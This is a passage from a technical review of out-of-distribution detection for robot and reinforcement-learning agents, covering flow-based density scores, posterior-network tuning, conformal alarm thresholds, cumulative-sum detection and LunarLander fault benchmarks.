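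Feng, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Topology-Matching Normalizing Flows for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Robot Learning*, change the base distribution instead of adding more layers to the flow. Their base starts with a normal distribution π(z), and a small network a(z | y) gives the probability of accepting a draw z for class y. The procedure redraws rejected points but accepts the T-th draw whatever its value. This produces the density

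p(z | y) = (1 − α) · a(z | y) π(z) / Z + α · π(z), with α = (1 − Z)^(T−1),

where Z is the average acceptance rate for the class. By learning to reject points in the middle, the network can split one peak into several. The last term leaves a trace of the bridge. If half of all draws are accepted and T is 10, α is about 0.002, so the base density in a fully rejected area is about 500 times lower than in the original normal distribution.

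Training uses an information-bottleneck objective, which balances an accurate overall density against a clear separation of the classes. Feng and colleagues tested the flow on object detection, where a network finds and labels objects in photographs. They fitted it to the label scores of a trained detector, which left the detector's predictions unchanged. The unfamiliar inputs were objects from classes left out of training.

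| Density model | AUROC, Pascal VOC | AUROC, COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.900 | 0.902 |
| Flow, single normal peak | 0.915 | 0.924 |
| Flow, learned base, no bottleneck | 0.919 | 0.924 |
| Flow, mixture of normal peaks, bottleneck | 0.934 | 0.924 |
| Flow, learned base, bottleneck | 0.946 | 0.934 |

The learned base added little without the bottleneck, so matching the shape of the data does not by itself explain the improvement. The gain is clearer at the low false-positive rates that a robot needs. At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent on Pascal VOC, the full method detected 78.5 per cent of unfamiliar objects, compared with 72.2 per cent for the single-peak flow and 54.1 per cent for the Mahalanobis distance.

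Feng and colleagues also tested the method on a flying inspection robot. The robot's object detector had been trained only on synthetic images to recognise a valve and a crawler robot, and the flow had to flag its false detections in real images. The flow did this better than the alternatives at low false-alarm rates and added little computation on the robot's onboard processor. However, it monitored the robot's vision rather than the policy that controlled its flight.

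### Watching a robot arm for failures

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAIL-Detect, which was designed to monitor robot arm policies while they act. These policies learn by imitating human demonstrations and have no reward or Q-values. Their training data consist of successful runs, so the detector treats a failing run as out-of-distribution.

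Its main score, logpZO, comes from flow matching, a way of training a network to move data gradually towards random noise:

1. Training takes an observation O, which combines image features with the robot's own state, and a random vector Z from a standard normal distribution. For a random s between 0 and 1, the network f receives the mixture O + s(Z − O) and learns to predict Z − O.
2. During a run, the detector computes O + f(O, 0), an estimate of the noise vector that corresponds to the new observation.
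3. The score is the squared length of this estimate. The system raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold that varies over the course of the run, which Xu and colleagues set using other successful runs.

Calculating the exact density of O also requires summing how much the flow expands or compresses space along the whole path, which is difficult for observations with hundreds or thousands of numbers. The study attempts this calculation for a competing score, lopO, but omits it for logpZO.

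If training pairs observations and noise at random, the best prediction at s = 0 is −O, because the noise averages zero. A well-trained network would then return a noise estimate near zero for any familiar observation, whereas Xu and colleagues describe the estimate as close to a draw from the normal distribution. The score therefore seems to work more like a prediction error than an exact density. This would make it similar to random network distillation (RND), another score in the study, which measures how badly a trained network imitates a fixed random one.

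The simulated tasks were putting a square nut on a peg, moving a can, passing a hammer between two arms, and assembling a frame to hang a tool. To create unfamiliar conditions, Xu and colleagues raised the camera by 10 centimetres partway through the run. This lowered the success rate of one kind of policy from 0.77 to 0.53 on the tool task. On a real two-armed robot, the tasks were folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. The unfamiliar conditions there included a crumpled towel with a spatula beside it, and a green cleaning towel in place of the usual white or grey one.

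Unusually, the study included NatPN and deep evidential regression among the nine scores it compared. It made 16 comparisons in simulation, using two measures of accuracy on four tasks, each under familiar and changed conditions.

| Score | Among the best three | Best |
|---|---|---|
| logpZO | 11 of 16 | 9 or 10 of 16 |
| RND | 10 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| STAC (consistency of planned actions) | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
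| Distance to the nearest training cluster | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The paper gives both 9 and 10 as the number of wins for logpZO. Unless there were ties, at most one win remains for the other five scores, including NatPN, deep evidential regression and lopO. However, NatPN was at a disadvantage because Xu and colleagues grouped the observations into clusters and trained it to predict the cluster, so its evidence had no connection to the robot's actions. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a posterior network built into a critic would perform.

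When Xu and colleagues took the most accurate score in each setting, balanced accuracy was moderate, averaging about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on the real robot. An engineer has to choose one score in advance, so accuracy in practice would probably be lower. On the real robot, logpZO was among the best three scores in nine of 12 comparisons and the best in seven, but each setting had at most 50 test runs.

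logpZO often raised alarms early enough to be useful. In simulation, it was among the three scores fastest to raise an alarm in seven of eight settings, and on the real robot its alarms came well before a successful run would normally end. In some runs, the score rose just as the nut slipped out of the gripper or the hammer fell. Computing logpZO took about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC, which is slower because it samples 256 possible action sequences. STAC also usually raised its alarm only after a successful run would have finished.

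False alarms were common in changed scenes on the real robot. With thresholds set in familiar scenes, some scores flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that these successes were often slow or jerky and perhaps deserved a warning. Setting new thresholds in the changed scenes helped, but this requires successful runs there, which an operator won't have when the change is unexpected. The scores also sometimes relied on simple signals, such as whether the gripper was open, and ignored much of the image.

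The approach may not carry over to reinforcement learning. A demonstration dataset contains few failures, so a dropped hammer scores as unfamiliar, but a reinforcement learning agent usually drops many hammers while it learns. If engineers fit the density to the agent's whole training history, failures will score as familiar. Fitting it only to the final policy's successful runs would avoid this, but the detector would then also flag recoverable states that the agent handled well in training.

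### High density in unfamiliar images

All these detectors assume that familiar inputs have a higher density than unfamiliar ones. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports exceptions for Glow, a large flow trained directly on image pixels. The paper measures density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density.

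| Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the gap in the first row amounts to about 3,300 bits per image. The flow trained on CIFAR-10 typically assigned images of house numbers a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher than it assigned CIFAR-10 images. Two other types of density model had the same error. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not assign a higher density to CIFAR-10 images.

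In the flow trained on CIFAR-10, the density of the latent point was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be, but the volume term, which accounts for stretching, raised their overall density above that of the CIFAR-10 images. Leaving out that term, as logpZO does, does not necessarily solve the problem, because flows with the same volume term for every image also gave house numbers higher density. Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by the location and variance of the data. A wide normal distribution is densest at its centre, so unfamiliar inputs that cluster tightly near the centre can score above the widely scattered training data.

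*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) attributes the failure to what flows learn from pixels. Many image flows use coupling layers, which transform one part of an image based on the rest. The density is high when the layer can predict the pixels it transforms, and the easiest way to do that is to copy their neighbours. This works on almost any image with smooth areas, so a flow trained only on clothing could fill in the missing pixels of handwritten digits. When Kirichenko and colleagues limited the capacity of the networks inside these layers, the flow had to learn more about its training images, and detection improved.

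For agents, this is mainly a reason not to fit flows to raw camera frames. The radial flows in posterior networks have no coupling layers and work on short latent vectors, so the neighbouring-pixel explanation doesn't apply to them. They could still assign a very high density to an abnormal input near the centre of a wide distribution, such as the output of a frozen sensor that reports its average value on every channel.

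### The same data in other coordinates

A better density model would not entirely solve the problem. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that even the exact density depends on how engineers choose to represent the data.

Suppose a vehicle's familiar speeds v lie between 0 and 1 and have density 2v, so high speeds are more common. An engineer could instead record v², which is proportional to kinetic energy, or v³, which is proportional to the power lost to air resistance. Each of the three quantities contains the same information. By the change-of-variables formula, the density of v² is 2v/(2v) = 1, and the density of v³ is 2v/(3v²) = 2/(3v).

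| Recorded quantity | Density when v = 0.2 | Density when v = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| v | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| v² | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| v³ | 3.3 | 0.8 |

A detector that flags low density would score the slow vehicle as more anomalous when the input is v and the fast one as more anomalous when it is v³. With v², it would score them equally. In one dimension, replacing each value with the share of the data below it always makes the density uniform in this way. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives a similar example with normally distributed data, where the anomalies still have high values after this transformation but the density there is no longer low.

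Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, an invertible transformation can give each point any chosen positive density. In two or more dimensions, such a transformation can also swap the densities of a familiar point and an unfamiliar one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. So density can rank individual inputs wrongly even when the latent space follows a normal distribution exactly.

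The same argument applies to posterior networks. Their encoder sets the coordinates, and training can stretch some regions and compress others for reasons unrelated to how often the agent visits them. A change of units alone doesn't affect the ranking by exact density, because it multiplies every value by the same constant. These theorems show only that density guarantees nothing by itself, not how often an ordinary encoder reverses the ranking.

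### Features, typicality and ratios

The most common response is to fit the density to features learned for a task, as MDX, the posterior-network agent and EVORA do. FAIL-Detect also uses image features trained with the policy. Kirichenko and colleagues found that flows detect unfamiliar images better from high-level features than from pixels. However, feature collapse remains possible, and Le Lan and Dinh point out that an invertible change of coordinates can reorder densities even when the features contain only relevant information. Fitting a flow after the encoder has finished training also gave mixed results in tests of PostNet and EVORA.

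A typicality test flags densities that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. In a standard normal distribution with d dimensions, the density peaks at the centre, but for large d nearly all samples lie at a distance of about √d from it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore compare the average log-density of M new inputs with the average over the training data:

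| −(1/M) Σ log p(xₘ) − H | > ε,

where H is the training average of −log p(x). They choose the threshold ε by repeatedly sampling groups of M inputs from held-out familiar data. House numbers at 2.389 bits per dimension would stand out from CIFAR-10 at 3.464, and the test did succeed in several of the difficult image cases. Its results varied greatly between density models, though, and it misses unfamiliar inputs whose densities happen to match the familiar ones. In the speed example, v² has the same density everywhere, so every familiar or unfamiliar speed between 0 and 1 would count as typical.

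The test works best on groups of inputs that are either all familiar or all unfamiliar. Kirichenko and colleagues consider such groups unrealistic for most applications, but an agent receives a stream of observations, and many faults last for several steps. However, the test assumes independent inputs, and successive observations from a moving lander are strongly related, so engineers would have to set the threshold using whole stretches of flight instead of shuffled observations.

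A likelihood ratio divides the density of familiar data by the density of a broad background of possible inputs. Changing coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. If the background speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ratio is 2v whether the engineer records v, v² or v³. Ren and colleagues used such a ratio for images to cancel out the parts of the density that come from the background of a picture. They trained the background model on perturbed versions of the data.

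The background is hard to choose because choosing it means guessing what unfamiliar inputs look like. For the lander, engineers could use states from random actions or all states within the simulator's limits, and each choice would produce a different ranking. The tests of typicality and likelihood ratios described here used prediction datasets, not agents. Le Lan and Dinh mention exploration methods in reinforcement learning that estimate how much an agent would learn from a new state, a quantity that doesn't depend on the coordinates. Those methods steer agents towards unfamiliar states during training, whereas an alarm has to recognise such states after training has stopped.

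## Tuning the models and setting the alarm threshold

Engineers choose a posterior network's settings before training and its alarm threshold afterwards. A poor setting can ruin the detector without affecting how well the agent performs, so testing the agent's performance won't reveal the mistake. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) warns that methods relying on a single network can be very sensitive to its architecture, training procedure and training data. Most evidence on individual settings comes from image and tabular prediction.

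### What each setting does

| Setting | What it controls | Published choices |
|---|---|---|
| Latent dimension | how much information the encoder can keep | 6 (PostNet), 16 (DQN), 64 (CIFAR images, 2023) |
| Flow type and depth | how complicated a density the flow can fit | 6 radial maps (PostNet), 8 (DQN), 16 spline layers (2023) |
| Certainty budget | total evidence over the latent space | number of examples (PostNet), exponential in the latent dimension (NatPN) |
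| Prior strength | evidence needed to outweigh the prior | 1 for regression, number of classes for classification |
| Entropy weight | reward for spreading the distribution out | 10⁻⁵ (PostNet), 10⁻⁵ or less (NatPN) |

The encoder loses information needed for prediction if the latent space has too few dimensions, but too many make the density harder for the flow to fit. Charpentier and colleagues found that PostNet did well on the motor data with 6 or 10 dimensions and worse with 32.

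Flow depth and the budget can affect out-of-distribution detection even when accuracy barely changes. In the 2021 NatPN study, Charpentier and colleagues trained networks with 16 latent dimensions on handwritten digits and tested them on images of clothing. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, where 100 is perfect. Accuracy on digits was between 99.3 and 99.5 per cent in all eight cases.

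| Certainty budget | 8 radial maps | 16 radial maps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.2 | 99.6 |
| 2,981 | 83.0 | 99.5 |
| 8.9 million | 77.5 | 94.3 |
| 622 million | 72.7 | 91.1 |

Flow depth seems to matter in these figures, although the paper concludes that it usually makes little difference. The budget must affect detection through training, because multiplying every density by the same constant doesn't change the order of a trained network's scores. A larger budget lets the network assign plenty of evidence to familiar images without concentrating its density on them, which may explain the lower scores.

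Some combinations of settings fail completely. On CIFAR-10, a network with 32 dimensions, a budget of 1 and eight radial maps classified 10 per cent of images correctly, no better than guessing. The same network with 16 maps reached 84 per cent.

Batch normalisation after the encoder rescales each latent coordinate to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which keeps the latent vectors where the flow has some density. If all 16 coordinates of a vector equal 5, a flow that starts close to a standard normal distribution gives the vector e⁻²⁰⁰ times its peak density, which is too little for training to work. If they all equal 1, the factor is e⁻⁸. When Charpentier and colleagues fitted PostNet's flows to an already trained encoder on the motor data, accuracy was 98 per cent with batch normalisation and 15 per cent without it. A deployed agent should use the averages stored during training, because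 recomputing them from recent inputs could hide a constant sensor error.

### Training the encoder and flow together

In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) varied these choices one at a time. They used image classifiers, mainly NatPN and a form of deep kernel learning, with five random seeds per setting. By default, they trained the encoder as an ordinary classifier, attached the flow, and then trained both together. In sequential training, they instead kept the encoder fixed after attaching the flow.

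The table shows NatPN's results on CIFAR-100, with evidence as the OOD score. The last column leaves out unscaled images, which every version detected perfectly.

| Second stage of training | Accuracy | AUROC, five unfamiliar datasets | AUROC without unscaled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 71.1% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Joint, batch normalisation | 71.6% | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Joint, encoder's last layer reset | 71.6% | 0.69 | 0.61 |
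| Sequential | 72.0% | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Sequential, batch normalisation | 72.0% | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Sequential, encoder's last layer reset | 71.8% | 0.62 | 0.52 |

As in EVORA's terrain test, joint training gave better detection in every pair, although sequential training was slightly more accurate. Without the easy dataset, two of the sequential versions did worse than guessing. In all six versions, the entropy of the class probabilities was a better OOD score than the evidence, with an average AUROC of 0.74 to 0.75 over the five datasets.

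Separate learning rates help because a trained encoder needs only small adjustments, while a new flow starts untrained. For CIFAR images, the study's table of defaults lists NatPN learning rates of 0.00001 for the encoder and 0.005 for the rest of the network. One passage in the appendix assigns these rates to deep kernel learning instead, so anyone repeating the work should test both versions. On their harder datasets, both NatPN studies also trained the flow alone before and after joint training.

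Charpentier and colleagues replaced the radial flow with a more flexible spline flow, which is built from adjustable piecewise curves, and gave it a learned base distribution. This raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.51 to 0.73, while accuracy improved by only half a percentage point.

Changing the prior strength or the entropy weight did not consistently improve performance, and too large an entropy weight reduced it. This finding may not apply to agents. A uniform prior never changes which class is most probable in classification, but each action in a Q-learning agent has its own evidence, so the prior's strength can change both the chosen action and the TD target.

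The study gives only limited support for constraints against feature collapse. Residual connections provided most of the protection, and a reconstruction term did not prevent collapse in a two-dimensional test. Constraints could also reduce accuracy on shifted data. For example, an encoder that had to preserve colour was worse at recognising coloured digits.

### The search inside a Q-learning agent

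For their 2022 agent, Charpentier and colleagues tried flow depths of 8, 16 and 32 and latent dimensions of 8, 16 and 32. They chose a flow depth of 8 and a latent dimension of 16. Batch normalisation made the results steadier, and the agent performed well with all the other settings. They tested sensitivity to these settings only on CartPole.

The random-number test may have been too easy to reveal differences between the settings. An easy test hid large ones in the 2021 search by Charpentier and colleagues on bike-rental data. The reported NatPN settings all scored 100 on unscaled inputs, but their scores on the missing winter data ranged from 21.1 to 72.1. The settings at these two extremes had almost the same prediction error, 60.1 and 61.9.

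### Regulariser weight and target scale

Direct evidential networks have no flow or budget, so the regulariser weight λ matters more. According to Shen and colleagues' analysis, a classifier's total evidence tends towards 1/λ, so any change to λ requires a new alarm threshold.

In deep evidential regression, the effect of λ also depends on the units of the target. The penalty is λ · |y − m| · (2ν + α), so if ν = 10, α = 6 and a Q-value prediction is wrong by 10, the penalty is 260λ. If the engineer divides all rewards by 100, the Q-values and the error shrink by the same factor, and the penalty falls to 2.6λ. The likelihood term changes only by a constant if the network rescales its outputs to match, so λ has to be 100 times larger to keep the same balance between the two terms.

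The epistemic variance shrinks by a factor of 10,000, so its threshold must change too. Engineers should therefore set the reward scale before training and leave it unchanged. Dividing the rewards by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best, but recalculating that constant during training would make old and new scores incomparable.

### Choosing settings without knowing the faults

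An agent's return is a poor guide to how well it detects out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. In the 2022 study, the four kinds of agent learned at similar speeds but differed greatly in how well they detected random states. Choosing the most accurate model can also make detection worse. On the motor data, Charpentier and colleagues found that PostNet was more accurate with six radial maps per class than with two (98.0 per cent against 96.1), but its OOD score was lower (88.7 against 98.0). On the smaller Segment dataset, six maps were better on both measures.

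Choosing the setting that scores best on known OOD data has a different problem, because it favours detectors that suit those examples. The NatPN settings used for the main CIFAR-10 results had the best evidence scores in the search on both house numbers and celebrity photographs, but not the best accuracy. If the OOD scores influenced that choice, the published results are somewhat optimistic. Training on known OOD data strengthens this bias, as with the Prior Network that learned to detect house numbers but did poorly on celebrity photographs.

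There are three workable substitutes, each with its own limits.

An engineer can hold out a region of the familiar data before training, then test whether the detector flags it. This reveals differences that extreme inputs hide, as the winter rentals did. A setting chosen this way can also work well on other unfamiliar data. In the normal-distribution version of the bike-rental test, the setting that scored best on winter data also scored best on spring data and close to the best on autumn data (32.8 against 35.6). However, this evidence comes from one table of bike rentals, where the missing seasons are closely related.

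In a simulator, an engineer can create synthetic faults by freezing sensors, delaying readings or changing gravity. Testing each fault at several strengths lets the engineer check that uncertainty rises as the agent's reward falls. Success on one type of fault may not carry over to another, as the 2022 agent's trouble with perturbed actions showed, so the engineer should tune the settings on some types and reserve others for a final test.

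**Coverage tests.** On familiar data, a 90 per cent prediction interval should contain about 90 per cent of the targets. Charpentier and colleagues measured how far the actual shares were from the intended ones for the bike rentals. All 20 settings with four latent dimensions had errors above 18, and none scored above 35 on winter data, so a coverage test could have ruled out these poor detectors. But two settings with 32 dimensions had similar errors of 2.2 and 1.9 and winter scores of 35.1 and 72.1, so the test could not have identified the best detector.

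A coverage test can compare an agent's predicted returns with the actual discounted returns of new flights. It checks uncertainty only in situations the agent reaches, so it has to be used alongside tests on unfamiliar states.

The flow's average log-density on new flights in familiar conditions can't be used to compare different encoders, because it depends on the scale of the latent space. Halving every coordinate in a 16-dimensional latent space raises the density by a factor of 2¹⁶, or 65,536, without adding any information.

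### False alarms over a whole flight

Once the network is finished, the engineer needs a threshold. SEVI's designers had examples of failures for this, but often only familiar data is available. The simplest rule uses a percentile of the scores from familiar flights that played no part in training. The 99th percentile gives a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent per step. If steps were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 500-step flight would be

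1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99.

A rate of 0.01 per cent per step would reduce this to 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.05.

Successive steps in a real flight are not independent. Suppose high scores come in bursts of 50 steps, one every 5,000 steps. The rate is still 1 per cent per step, but only about one flight in ten contains a burst. The chance of a false alarm during a flight cannot exceed the sum of the rates for each step, so a rate of 0.01 per cent per step limits it to at most 5 per cent, however the steps are related. Such a small rate is hard to measure because 10,000 familiar steps contain only one false alarm on average.

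Another rule sets the threshold at the highest score in the validation data. Like EVORA's most lenient cutoff, this threshold depends on a single example, which may be faulty. Adding more validation data can only raise the threshold or leave it unchanged.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration turns a percentile rule into a guarantee. The engineer collects n familiar scores, chooses a false-alarm rate α, and sets the threshold at the k-th smallest score, where

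k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The alarm sounds only when a new score is above the threshold. With 99 scores and α = 0.05, k is 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. The new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and only the top five places cause an alarm, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5 per cent. With fewer than 19 scores, k is larger than the number of scores, n, and no finite threshold can guarantee this rate.

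The argument requires the scores to be exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Scores within a flight are not exchangeable, because neighbouring steps have similar scores and a landing differs from an early descent. Ten thousand steps from 20 flights may contain little more information than 20 independent scores.

Calibrating on whole flights avoids this problem. The engineer records the highest score in each flight and applies the conformal rule to these maxima. If the starting conditions are drawn independently from the same distribution and the policy is frozen, the flights are exchangeable even though their steps are not. With 99 flights, setting the threshold at the 95th smallest maximum means that a new familiar flight has at most a 5 per cent chance of any false alarm.

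This figure is an average over possible sets of calibration flights. For any one set of 99, the true rate typically differs from 5 per cent by about 2 percentage points. The guarantee no longer holds if the engineer uses the calibration flights to choose settings, retrains the policy or deploys it for longer flights. It also does not limit missed faults.

A whole-flight threshold is usually higher than one based on single steps, so some alarms come later. One noisy phase can also raise the threshold for the entire flight. FAIL-Detect's time-varying threshold addresses this, but it works best when flights follow a similar schedule.

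### Adding up weak warnings

A fault may raise the score only slightly but for many steps. A cumulative sum can detect this sooner than a threshold on single steps. Let sₜ be the score at step t, rescaled so that familiar scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Starting from C₀ = 0, the detector computes

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + sₜ − 0.5)

and raises an alarm when Cₜ passes a limit. Subtracting 0.5 makes the sum fall back towards zero during normal flight.

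The table compares a single-step threshold of 3.72 with a cumulative limit of 7.4. If scores are independent and normally distributed, both give about a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in 500 steps. The delays for the cumulative sum are approximate and are calculated with the sum starting at zero.

| Rise in average score | Mean delay, single-step threshold | Mean delay, cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
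| 1 standard deviation | 306 steps | 15 steps |
| 2 standard deviations | 23 steps | 5 to 6 steps |
| 4 standard deviations | 1.6 steps | 2.6 steps |

The cumulative sum detects weak, lasting faults much faster and sudden, severe ones slightly slower. Correlated scores can make it raise more false alarms than this calculation predicts, because several high scores in a row add up. The engineer can correct for this by using the highest Cₜ from each entire flight to calibrate the limit.

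### A tuning procedure for LunarLander

The procedure below combines the findings above but has not been tested as a whole. Its cut-offs are starting points, not published recommendations.

1. **Fix the scales.** Divide rewards by 100. Standardise the six continuous inputs with averages from an initial set of flights, and keep those values. Use the negative logarithm of the evidence for the chosen action as the OOD score.
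2. **Define the candidates.** Start with the published LunarLander encoder, which has three layers of 128 units, and add batch normalisation. Try latent dimensions of 8, 16 and 32, radial flows of depth 8 and 16, and a spline flow. For each, try the same learning rate throughout and a rate for the flows and decoders 10 times higher than the encoder's. Keep the budget rule and prior fixed. This gives 18 candidates, each with five random seeds.
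3. **Hold out a region.** Stop every training flight that drifts further right than 0.4, and discard the transition that crosses the line. After training, place the lander beyond the line and record its scores.
4. **Choose the settings.** Reject candidates that average fewer than 200 points in the original reward units or have poor coverage of actual returns. For the rest, measure AUROC on the held-out region, a tilt sensor stuck at zero, and weaker gravity. Choose the candidate with the highest worst score, so that an easy test can't hide a failure.
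5. **Retrain and freeze.** Train the chosen design with the region included, then freeze the policy, the flows and the batch-normalisation averages. Use 50 new familiar flights to rescale the OOD score for the cumulative sum.
6. **Set the limit.** Run another 199 familiar flights and record the highest cumulative sum in each. For a 5 per cent false-alarm rate per flight, use the 190th smallest value.
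7. **Test once.** Run 200 more familiar flights. About ten should raise an alarm, though anything from two to 18 would be unsurprising. Then test the reserved faults, such as a stuck left engine, delayed readings and a heavier payload. For each, record the share of flights with an alarm after the fault begins, the delay, and whether the alarm came early enough to prevent a crash.
8. **Save the details.** Keep the random seeds, scaling values, rejected settings and limit. Repeat steps 5 to 7 whenever the policy or detector changes, with new flights for calibration and testing.

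## What control benchmarks reveal about missed and false alarms

OOD-RL-Bench, which Mittag and colleagues released in July 2026, compares detectors fairly by running them all on the same LunarLander flights. Neither it nor the larger follow-up from November 2026 includes a direct evidential network or a posterior network. The results therefore provide only indirect evidence about those methods, through detectors that use similar information.

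### Nine faults in one lander

The benchmark uses a single DQN that lands well, with an average return of about 230. It fits eight detectors to the same 30 normal flights of up to 500 steps. Each of nine faults occurs in 20 further flights, always starting at step 166.

Four faults act on the simulator while the agent flies. An engine sticks, all the lander's movements become larger, the same increase builds up over 200 steps, or movements become larger only when the agent fires the main engine. The other five faults alter the recorded readings after the flight, so the agent never reacts to them. A real sensor fault would also cause poor actions and then stranger states, which might make the fault easier to detect.

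The simplest way to score a detector, comparing its output before and after step 166, can mislead because scores also drift during normal flights. A detector whose score always rises from 1 near the start to 3 near the end will appear to detect any fault, even one that doesn't exist. Mittag and colleagues checked for this by labelling the later part of normal flights as faulty. A detector that measures Lyapunov divergence, which is how quickly neighbouring trajectories separate, reached an AUROC of 0.812 on these imaginary faults.

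Each faulty flight is therefore paired with a normal one from the same random seed, and their scores are compared at matching steps. With this matching, the Lyapunov detector's average over the nine real faults fell from 0.901 to 0.539, barely better than guessing. Kernel density scores drift the other way, because the lander's later states are more familiar than its earlier ones. Kernel density scored 0.376 on the imaginary faults for this reason, so an unmatched comparison would tend to understate its ability.

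The table gives the best detector for each fault. False-positive rates are measured at a 95 per cent true-positive rate. The delay is the average number of steps before the first alarm. If the alarm never sounds, the delay is counted as 334 steps, the maximum.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False-positive rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | time-series features | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.1 |
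| Readings drop to zero | time-series features | 0.998 | 0.000 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | time-series features | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.0 |
| Readings shift and spread out | kernel density | 0.997 | 0.006 | 0.0 |
| Larger movements | dynamics ensemble | 0.927 | 0.170 | 297 |
| Stuck engine | kernel density | 0.919 | 0.509 | 45 |
| Gradually larger movements | dynamics ensemble | 0.869 | 0.487 | 326 |
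| Delayed readings | dynamics ensemble | 0.697 | 0.846 | 323 |
| Larger movements with main engine only | dynamics ensemble | 0.636 | 0.876 | 334 |

The time-series detector summarises a short window of recent readings, for instance by their average and spread. The dynamics ensemble predicts the next state from the current state and action, then checks the prediction. The ensemble had the highest average AUROC, at 0.874, followed by the time-series detector at 0.839. Kernel density averaged 0.730, but only about 0.66 without the two faults on which it came first.

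The last row may understate how well the ensemble detects altered movements. Every step after the fault begins counts as faulty, including steps on which the main engine is off and the lander moves normally. If the engine fired on 27 per cent of steps, a detector that caught every altered movement and guessed on the rest would score 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.5 ≈ 0.64.

### Good ranking, late alarms

The dynamics ensemble ranked steps best on average but was the slowest to raise an alarm. It took an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334, and 115 even on the fault it flagged fastest. Mittag and colleagues had set its threshold at the highest score on held-out normal data, whereas most of the other detectors used a high percentile. The time-series features took 49 steps on average. When movements became larger, they raised an alarm after 27 steps and the ensemble after 297, although their AUROCs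 were close (0.899 for the features and 0.927 for the ensemble).

A lower threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. The follow-up by Mittag and colleagues used the 95th percentile of normal scores for nearly every detector, and the same kind of ensemble then had an average delay of 12.5 steps. The threshold explains only part of this improvement, because the follow-up mainly covers easier faults. This threshold also raises an alarm on about 5 per cent of normal steps, or 25 steps in a 500-step flight. At that rate, a detector whose scores were unaffected by faults would raise an alarm after about 20 steps on average, if its scores were independent from step to step. Some of the short delays in the follow-up may therefore come from alarms that occurred by chance soon after a fault.

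A high AUROC doesn't rule out frequent false alarms. Kernel density scored 0.919 on the stuck engine, yet catching 95 per cent of the faulty steps would mean flagging 51 per cent of normal ones. One likely reason is that the lander's states still look normal just after the engine sticks, so only a very low threshold catches those steps. On average over the nine faults, the ensemble would flag 38 per cent of normal steps and kernel density 61 per cent.

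### What a single state leaves out

The follow-up gives separate kernel density results for several faults, where the first study reports only an average. It uses ten separately trained LunarLander agents and five levels of severity, so the figures differ from those above. The table gives AUROC.

| LunarLander fault | Kernel density | Ensemble disagreement | Transition model without action | Dynamics ensemble |
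|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings shuffled in time | 0.647 | 0.668 | 0.955 | 0.932 |
| Larger movements | 0.602 | 0.536 | 0.803 | 0.790 |
| Gradually larger movements | 0.556 | 0.526 | 0.720 | 0.729 |
| Delayed readings | 0.509 | 0.518 | 0.517 | 0.733 |

Kernel density estimation misses altered dynamics when each state still looks ordinary. If the lander normally loses 0.01 units of height in one step and now loses 0.022, a transition model's prediction is immediately off by 0.012.

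Delayed readings are harder to detect (third column). If every reading is ten steps late, two successive readings still form a real transition that the lander made ten steps earlier, so a model that ignores the action can detect only the jump when the delay begins. After that, the only sign of the delay is the mismatch between the current action and the old readings. Even this mismatch disappears when the agent has repeated the same action for longer than the delay, which may be why the dynamics ensemble reaches only 0.733.

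A posterior network that examines one state at a time would also miss this fault, because a late reading receives the same evidence as the original. Giving each action its own flow wouldn't help in a live system, because the agent would choose its action from the late reading, and that state-action pair is familiar too.

Evidential dynamics models share a weakness with ensemble disagreement, because the epistemic variance of their NIG distribution over the next state also does not take the actual outcome into account. To detect altered physics in a familiar state, an engineer would have to compare the outcome with the predicted distribution, for example by using the Student-t probability of the observed next state as a second score. Neither LunarLander study tested such a detector.

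### Checking predictions against outcomes

The dynamics ensemble in these tests is the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), which Haider and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each network outputs a distribution over the next state for a given state and action. In the version Mittag and colleagues tested, the detector draws several next states from each network, and its score is the smallest squared distance between any draw and the actual next state.

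Taking the smallest distance makes the detector tolerant of noise. If gusts push the lander 0.1 to the left or right with equal probability, an average prediction of 0 is wrong by 0.1 every time, but some of the sampled states should be close to the actual one. Taking the smallest distance can also make the detector miss unfamiliar states. When the networks' predictions differ widely there, the sampled states cover a large area, and one of them may fall near the outcome by chance.

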